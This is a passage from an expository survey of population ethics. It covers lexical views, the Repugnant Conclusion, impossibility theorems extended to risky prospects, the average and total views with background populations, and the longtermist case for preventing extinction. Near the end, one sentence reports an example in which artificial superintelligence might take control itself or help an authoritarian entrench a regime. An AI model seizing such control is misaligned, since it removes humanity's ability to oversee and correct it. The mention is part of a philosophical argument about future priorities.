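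To explain why it helps to avoid determinate counterexamples, Thomas imagines looking for a man named Fred, knowing little about him except that he is tall. Of the two men in the room, one is clearly not tall and the other is a borderline case, so we should guess that Fred is the second. Likewise, if we find a condition compelling, we should prefer a theory on which it is almost determinately true to one on which it is determinately false. The analogy works for single instances of the Quantity Condition, but less well for the condition as a whole. Wherever S is placed, some instance fails, so the general condition is determinately false in the model.

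Francis doubts that indeterminacy makes such failures acceptable. Suppose one person falls from level 51 to level 50 while a million others rise from level 1 to level 50. In Thomas's model this is an improvement on 20 of the 21 placings, but if S is 50 it makes things worse, because the only very good life is lost. So it is not determinately an improvement. Francis finds even this hard to believe, since the million people gain so much and the one person loses so little. Thomas's answer depends on whether we can intuitively distinguish what is determinately true from what is very nearly so. If we can't, our intuitions do not count heavily against the model.

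Vagueness does not help with the Inequality Aversion Condition. If 1,000 people fall from level 100 to level 2 while any number of others rise from level 1 to level 2, all the very good lives disappear. The change is for the worse wherever the line is placed between 40 and 60, so the condition definitely fails. Thomas accepts this, having already argued that the condition is not compelling.

The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle also fails outright if we measure total welfare by adding up the integers. One person at level 100 and 99 people at level 1 have a total of 199. A hundred people at level 2 have a higher total, 200, and are perfectly equal. Yet the model ranks them lower on every placing because none of their lives is very good. We could avoid this result by redefining total welfare as a pair whose first number is the balance of very good over very bad lives. The model would then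 satisfy the principle in the same way total lexic utilitarianism does. But this would hardly satisfy someone who finds the principle compelling on the integer scale.

### One second of pain

Denying that a second of pain is always a small loss of welfare leaves another problem. Thornley restates Small Steps in terms of slight differences described without mentioning welfare, such as one more second of pain or of conversation with a loved one. In this version, a finite series of such differences connects lives at any two welfare levels. This is harder to deny than Thomas's version, because someone who thinks that a particular second makes an enormous difference to welfare can still accept it.

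Thornley uses this premise to state a dilemma for lexical views, on which enough wonderful lives are not worse than any number of lives barely worth living. The dilemma involves a series of lives from wonderful to barely worth living, each with one more second of pain than the last. If at every step enough of the later lives were better than any given number of the earlier ones, transitivity would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, so on a lexical view this must fail at some step. Separability then implies that a single life before this step is not worse than any number of lives after it. If all populations are comparable, the single life is better than any number of the later lives, although each of those has only one more second of pain. In Thomas's model with S at 50, one life at level 51 is better than any number at level 50.

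The alternative is to say that some populations are incomparable, as Nebel's lexical-threshold view does. It adds up important and trivial goods separately, as in total lexic utilitarianism, but the important goods take priority only if the difference in their totals exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and each excellent life contains one unit of important goods. Eleven excellent lives are then better than any number of mediocre lives that contain only trivial goods. One excellent life is incomparable with a million such mediocre lives, and no number of mediocre lives is better than one excellent life. Nebel adds a second threshold for trivial goods, because otherwise one excellent life would not be better than a single mediocre one.

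Nebel thinks this fits our judgements about what we may do. If we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or relieve a huge number of mild headaches, perhaps both choices are permissible. But if we can spare the prisoner a whole year of torture, it would be wrong to relieve the headaches instead.

But Handfield and Rabinowicz have proved that the incomparability has to be of an unusual kind. Ordinarily, if adding some benefit to the worse of two options makes them incomparable, adding still more makes that option the better one. In Thornley's example, two jobs pay the same salary, but one takes 40 hours a week and the other takes one minute less. Raising the salary of the longer job may make the two incomparable, and raising it further will make the longer job better. On the lexical view, no number of lives after the critical step is better than a single life before it. Handfield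 and Rabinowicz also think that vagueness doesn't remove the original difficulty, because the view still implies that there is a critical step, even if it is indeterminate where it is. Thomas and Nebel don't find this objectionable.

Thornley argues that giving up lexical views does not remove the problem. If we start with a long, turbulent life whose joys only just outweigh its sorrows and add pain one second at a time, the life eventually becomes bad. On the ordinary total view, one of those seconds turns a life worth living into one that is not. A single life without that second of pain is then better than any number of lives with it.

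This seems less troubling than the lexical case when measured by totals, because lives with no positive welfare add nothing good, however many there are. On a lexical view, each extra life after the critical step makes things better, yet together they never outweigh one life before it. Thornley replies that it still seems absurd for one second of pain to turn a long life from good to not good.

We could instead replace the sharp line with a critical range of lives between good and bad. Thornley shows that this leads to a different difficulty if we assume that, when we slightly improve or worsen a life in one of two incomparable populations, we can keep them incomparable by adding enough in-between lives to the other. Then, for any heaven and any hell, however large, some number of in-between lives is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell.

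### The Additive Impossibility Result

Ng's theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but violates the Mere Addition Principle. Rejecting that principle may seem reasonable, especially if inequality is bad. Arrhenius's sixth theorem seems to block this response, because it uses only Weak Non-Sadism, which says that there is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of good lives. But Francis argues that someone who rejects Mere Addition has reason to reject Weak Non-Sadism too. Such a person may think that adding enough barely good lives to a trillion excellent ones makes things worse than if everyone's life were barely good. Adding a few terrible lives instead may be less bad than that, in which case Weak Non-Sadism is false.

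Francis's Additive Impossibility Result therefore uses a weaker condition, which requires only that some population of bad lives is worse than any population of good lives when nobody else exists. To compensate, it uses a stronger condition against repugnance, which requires that adding some number of excellent lives is better than adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones, whoever else exists. Francis proves that no axiology meets these two conditions together with Finite Fine-Grainedness, General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority and the requirement that "better than" has no cycles.

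The proof starts with a huge population of barely good lives.

1. Some people fall to a terrible level while the others, who are far more numerous, rise slightly. By repeated use of General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, this is an improvement.
2. Excellent lives replace all the barely good lives and some of the terrible ones. The condition against repugnance makes this an improvement too.
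3. The people with excellent lives fall to a bad level, and the remaining people at the terrible level, who are numerous enough, rise to it. This is an improvement by inequality aversion, which follows from General Non-Elitism and small steps.

Everyone now has a bad life, and yet the population is supposedly better than the original one, in which every life was good.

Ng's theory fails the condition against repugnance. Suppose that 1,000 people live at level −100 whatever we do. If we add 1,000 people at level 100, the average and the score are both 0. If we instead add ten more people at level −100 and 200,000 people at level 1, the score is about 0.49, so the theory ranks this option higher. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole populations, but it implies a similar conclusion when other people exist whatever we do.

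Francis would give up the condition against repugnance and accept a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but expects few others to agree. Those who want to keep both the condition and the assumption of small steps have to deny at least one of the principles for populations of a fixed size, General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority. Francis finds these principles too compelling to deny.

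## Risk and the long-term future

So far we have compared populations, but in practice nobody can choose exactly which population will exist. A minister who makes childcare cheaper doesn't know how many children people will have, and a couple deciding whether to have a child don't know how many grandchildren would follow. Each of their options is a prospect, which may lead to different populations with different probabilities. Thornley argues that only a ranking of prospects can guide such decisions, and that versions of the impossibility theorems apply to these rankings even if Small Steps is false.

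### Splitting a large drop into small risks

Lexical views avoid the theorems because any series of welfare levels from blissful to drab contains a gap too large to count as a small loss. Thornley proposes crossing this gap by varying probability instead of welfare. Even if no life falls between one with autonomy and one of mere sensual pleasure, we can go from the certainty of the first to the certainty of the second by raising the risk of the second a little at a time.

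Risky Non-Elitism adapts the Non-Elitism Condition to these cases. It concerns a finite list of welfare levels from terrible to excellent, with at least one gap that is more than slight. One person is at some level on the list, and many others are at least two places lower. According to the condition, there are numbers k and n such that it never makes things worse to increase the person's risk of dropping one place by 1/k while raising n of the others to the level just below the person's original one. The same k and n must work whatever the person's risk already was.

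Since k can be as large as we like, the added risk can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley compares this to a coin that lands heads with that probability. If we had flipped it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. Surely enough benefits to other people can make up for a risk like that.

Suppose k is 1,000 and n is 50. Raising the person's risk from 0 to 0.001 while 50 others move up makes things no worse, and neither does raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 while another 50 move up. After 1,000 such changes, the person is certain to drop and 50,000 others are better off. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. So enough gains to others make up for a certain drop across the gap, which the lexical view denied. The original Non-Elitism Condition now holds for every level on the list, and Arrhenius's proofs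 work without Small Steps.

The argument requires a fixed increase in risk. If the first permitted increase were a quarter and each later one were half the one before, the risk would never reach one half. Ng's theory satisfies the Tradeoff Condition in a similar way, but the approach is harder to motivate here, because it is not clear why an extra risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should be harder to make up for just because the person already faces a larger risk.

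Thornley rebuilds all six theorems in this way. The first uses Risky Quantity, the principle that adding enough people at a lower positive level makes up for a slightly higher risk that everyone else drops to that level. The change matters most for the second and third theorems, which originally took the Inequality Aversion Condition as a premise. Thomas had good reasons to reject that premise, but Thornley derives it from Risky Non-Elitism, so a defender of the lexical view now has to reject Risky Non-Elitism, which is much more compelling.

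### What the lexical view must reject

We can extend total lexic utilitarianism to prospects by calculating expected total love and expected total money, and comparing love first. Suppose that one person is certain to live at (1, 0) and n others live at (0, 1). We then give the first person a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ risk of falling to (0, 2) and raise all the others to (0, 2). Expected money increases by slightly more than n, but expected love falls by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the change is for the worse even if n is a trillion trillion.

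Risky Non-Elitism is the only condition of the risky sixth theorem that the view violates. The view satisfies Risky General Non-Extreme Priority, for example, which allows a tiny extra risk to one person if enough others rise from drab lives to excellent ones, because even one such rise adds a whole unit of love. But violating Risky Non-Elitism is a serious problem in practice. Almost anything we do changes somebody's chance of love by more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so money would hardly ever affect which option is better.

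A defender could reply that this is just what it means for one good to take priority over another. In the thesis, Thomas connects lexical versions of utilitarianism with the denial of continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory. Under continuity, a guaranteed outcome is better than a gamble between something wonderful and something poorer than that outcome, if the chance of the wonderful result is small enough. But denying continuity has odd results even for a single person, who should prefer a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a life at (1, 0), with (0, 1) otherwise, to a guaranteed life at (0, 2).

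One response is to treat tiny probabilities as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses Kosonen's version of this proposal, which is meant to reconcile denying the Repugnant Conclusion with the plausible claim that a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a sufficiently small chance of a great one. Barrington objects that ignoring a possibility affects every other choice where it is relevant. For instance, someone who gives it zero probability will not take any bet on it.

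Ignoring tiny risks doesn't satisfy Risky Non-Elitism either, because the theorem is about tiny increases in risk. Suppose we ignore risks below one in a million. A person's risk could be just below this threshold, so that an extra 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it to one in a million. The risk would then count, and on the lexical view no gain in money could make up for it.

We could also deny that "at least as good as" is transitive for prospects, which Thornley considers drastic, or refuse to rank uncertain prospects at all, which would leave the minister without guidance. The remaining option is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley's paper doesn't argue for this, but Thornley prefers the total view, including the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on the grounds that every alternative is worse.

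The total view has its own difficulty with risk, at least if we rank prospects by expected total welfare. Compare a guaranteed million people at level 100 with a gamble that almost certainly leads to a million people at level −100, but has a one-in-a-million chance of 2 × 10¹⁴ people at level 1. The guaranteed total is 100,000,000 and the gamble's expected total is 100,000,100, so the gamble ranks higher, even though it will almost certainly produce a population in misery.

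### Other arguments from risk

Thomas had already used risk to argue against Parfit's Imprecise Lexical View in the introduction to the thesis. On this view, every life worth living is good in itself, and its value does not diminish as the number of lives grows. The view also holds that many lives of high quality are better than any number of lives of much lower quality.

Let A be a world of many excellent lives, and Z a larger world of lives barely worth living. Z+ has ten times as many people as Z, and Z++ has a trillion times as many as Z+. Suppose we can either have Z+ for certain or take a gamble that gives a small chance of A and otherwise leads to Z. Thomas finds it hard to deny that the gamble is worse if the chance of A is small enough.

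Suppose the gamble is worse when the chance is one in a hundred. Then A can't be better than Z by as much as a million times the difference between Z+ and Z, because even a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a large improvement would make the gamble better. But if the value of extra lives does not diminish, Z++ is better than Z by at least a million times that difference. So Z++ is better than A, which contradicts Parfit's second claim.

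Thomas allows that there may be ways to block the argument, but doesn't think imprecision is one of them, since one difference can be more than a million times greater than another without being any exact number of times greater. A defender of total lexic utilitarianism would instead reject the premise about the gamble. Thornley's argument is harder to resist at this point, because it doesn't involve comparing the sizes of differences in value.

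Arrhenius and H. Orri Stefánsson have also extended the impossibility theorems to prospects, though Thornley notes that their conditions less obviously remove the need for Small Steps. A simple way to extend any of the theorems is to use dominance, the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however things turn out. Suppose that, for each population in Arrhenius's proof, there is a prospect in which a coin toss decides between that population and some fixed alternative. By dominance, these prospects have the same ranking as the populations, so a contradiction about populations becomes one about prospects.

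Total lexic utilitarianism survives this extension, because ranking prospects by expected totals satisfies dominance and the underlying proofs still have the gaps that Thomas found. It is harder to reconcile with principles that trade probability against numbers. For instance, we might think that enough extra drab lives can always make up for a slightly lower chance of a blissful population. The lexical view implies that this is false, for the same reason that it violates Risky Non-Elitism.

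### The number of future lives

In the introduction to the thesis, Thomas uses a case about extinction to ask how much effort should go to the far future, but *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* draws no conclusions about this. In the case, the Earth will be vaporised next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless we prevent it. If we do, humanity will continue for a thousand generations, but everyone now alive will endure suffering slightly worse for them than the prospect of a painless death. If we are "neutral about making happy people", as Jan Narveson put it, we should apparently accept annihilation. But if more good lives means more good, we should ensure survival at almost any sacrifice to the present generation. Thomas observes that people seem to have strongly opposed intuitions about the case.

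Separable views tend to support survival, provided that future lives contribute positive value. On the total view, a life adds the same amount however many others there are, so a trillion good lives add a trillion times as much as one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use this reasoning to argue that the far-future effects of our present choices matter most. Their main estimate is that the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, largely because even a small chance of space settlement or digital minds greatly raises the average. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ lives.

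The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many future beings there will be. Spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. By their calculation, spending it on pandemic protection adds an expected 200 million future lives on the main estimate, but only 0.02 on a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future beings.

Average utilitarianism seems to give a very different answer. Suppose that 10¹⁰ people exist at level 1, and we can either raise them all to level 2 or create new people at level 1.5. On the total view, creating seven billion or more people is better. On the average view, raising the existing people is better however many we could create, because it brings the average to 2, while creating new people always leaves it below 1.5.

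But this ignores everyone the choice does not affect. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that many non-separable views approach separable ones as this background population grows. If N people with average welfare c exist whatever we do, adding one person at level w changes the average by (w − c)/(N + 1). When N is very large, the denominator hardly changes as we add more people, so each contributes roughly in proportion to w − c. The average view then approximates a critical-level view with critical level c. Various egalitarian views likewise approach prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off.

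The real background population may be large enough for this to matter. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas also count animals. They conservatively assume that there were 10¹¹ mammals at any time and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. A similar calculation gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over 500 million years. If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the mammal figure falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

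To see how this affects the average view, they suppose that 10¹⁰ people now live at an average welfare of 1, that 10¹⁷ people will live at an average of 2 if we avoid catastrophe, and that the background average is 0. They set the chance of catastrophe at one half. The table shows how much average welfare the present generation should give up per unit of reduction in that probability, for very small reductions.

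| View | Background population | Welfare per unit of probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | None | 2 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 4,001 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 19,990,000 |
| Critical-level, with a level of 0 | Any size | 20,000,000 |

For a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, the sacrifice on the average view rises from two billionths of a unit with no background population to about 0.02 units, or 2 per cent of the present generation's welfare, with the largest one. With the intermediate background population, the sacrifice is still thousands of times smaller than on the critical-level view, so even a background population that is huge by ordinary standards may not make the two views agree.

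Tarsney and Thomas argue that if defenders of the average view count only those who live in the part of the universe that our choices can still affect, they give up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction can also lead two people who accept the same theory but act at different times to work against each other and bring about a result that both consider worse than another they could have achieved.

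### Blissful and drab futures

Total lexic utilitarianism is separable, but unlike the additive views in Tarsney and Thomas's paper, it does not represent value as a sum of real numbers. Tarsney and Thomas note that such a departure can complicate the argument for preventing extinction without necessarily blocking it. Suppose one possible future contains 10¹⁰ blissful lives and another contains 10¹⁵ drab ones. In the lexical model, blissful lives are at (1, 0) and drab lives are at (0, 1). On the ordinary total view, they are at levels 100 and 1. A third option is a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of the blissful future, where otherwise nobody exists.

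| View | Blissful for certain | One-in-a-billion chance of blissful | Drab for certain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total lexic utilitarianism | (10¹⁰, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 10¹⁵) |
| Total utilitarianism | 10¹² | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |

On the ordinary total view, the drab future is a thousand times better than the certain blissful one and a trillion times better than the gamble. On the lexical view, it is worse than both. Many people will welcome the conclusion that it is worse than the certain blissful future, since this avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It is much harder to accept that it is worse than the gamble, because that means preferring almost certain extinction to 10¹⁵ lives worth living.

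The lexical view can still support preventing extinction. If the future would contain 10¹⁰ lives at (1, 0), reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds 10 expected units of love, which outweighs any benefit to the present generation that consists only of money. The reduction doesn't outweigh saving 11 people now who would each have a life at (1, 0), because the lexical view adds up higher goods across people just as the total view adds up welfare.

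If the future would be drab, reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would add (0, 10¹⁴) in expectation. Raising by one in a billion the chance that 10¹⁵ future people live at (1, 0) instead of (0, 1) would add (10⁶, −10⁶), which is better on the lexical view. On the ordinary total view, reducing the extinction risk is about a million times more valuable. So the lexical view favours survival if the future has a positive expected balance of higher goods, but it gives priority to the quality of that future over the number of people in it. If the balance is negative, the lexical view favours extinction, however many drab lives the future would contain.

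### Terrible lives

How a lexical view treats suffering matters because a negative balance is possible. In *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (2024), Baker considers views that give lexical priority to very good lives, very bad lives or both. On the Somber View, enough hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, but for any number of heavenly lives, enough barely good lives would be better.

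Given this asymmetry, barely bad lives can outweigh any number of barely good ones. Enough hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, so they also outweigh any number of barely good lives, and therefore any number of heavenly ones. Baker thinks the expected number of hellish lives in the future is large, given the historical record and the possibility of a lasting global dictatorship or the collapse of civilisation. Combined with expected value reasoning, the Somber View then implies that immediate, painless extinction would be better in expectation, which Baker finds hard to accept. The view also implies that a population of ten trillion heavenly lives and one hellish life is not good.

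Baker calls the opposite asymmetry the Rosy View, and rejects it because it implies that some number of heavenly lives makes a population good, no matter how many hellish lives it also contains. Baker considers Heavy Tails the least implausible lexical view. It gives both heavenly and hellish lives priority over less extreme lives, and lets them outweigh each other. On this view, whether extinction is better depends on the balance between heavenly and hellish lives.

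Total lexic utilitarianism has this structure if we count lives at (−1, 0) as hellish. It also shares a drawback of Heavy Tails. One life at (1, 0) and ten trillion at (0, −1) have a total of (1, −10¹³). This is better than no lives at all, even though every life but one is bad for the person living it.

Heavy Tails also implies a sharp break among bad lives, like the one among good lives in Thornley's dilemma. If we repeatedly make a long life of agony half a second shorter or its pain slightly milder, then at some step even ten billion of the resulting lives are not worse than one life from the step before. Baker suggests that these problems narrow the gap in plausibility between lexical views and the ordinary total view, and that the total view may then be preferable because it is simpler. But even if the total view ranks populations correctly, Baker does not accept that we ought to create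 a vast number of barely good lives instead of relieving the extreme suffering of existing people.

### How much effort the far future should get

Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism in their calculations but argue that their case is robust to plausible variations in population ethics, partly because we might improve the future without making it larger. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains that the case can rest on raising expected welfare given that a large future population will exist, which doesn't require that adding good lives is valuable in itself. Greaves and MacAskill's example is the development of artificial superintelligence, which might take control itself or allow an authoritarian leader to entrench a regime, in either case affecting a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts. A lexical view would favour work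 on this if it affects whether future people have the higher goods.

Uncertainty about population axiology may also lead us to favour large numbers of lives. Greaves and Ord consider choosing by expected moral value across the theories we find credible. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this approach tends towards the options that total and critical-level views rank highest, even if we give those views little credence.

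None of this settles how much of society's resources should go to the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not a more expansive one. Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on how little the world now spends on the best long-term projects, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if those projects already received 10 per cent of global GDP.
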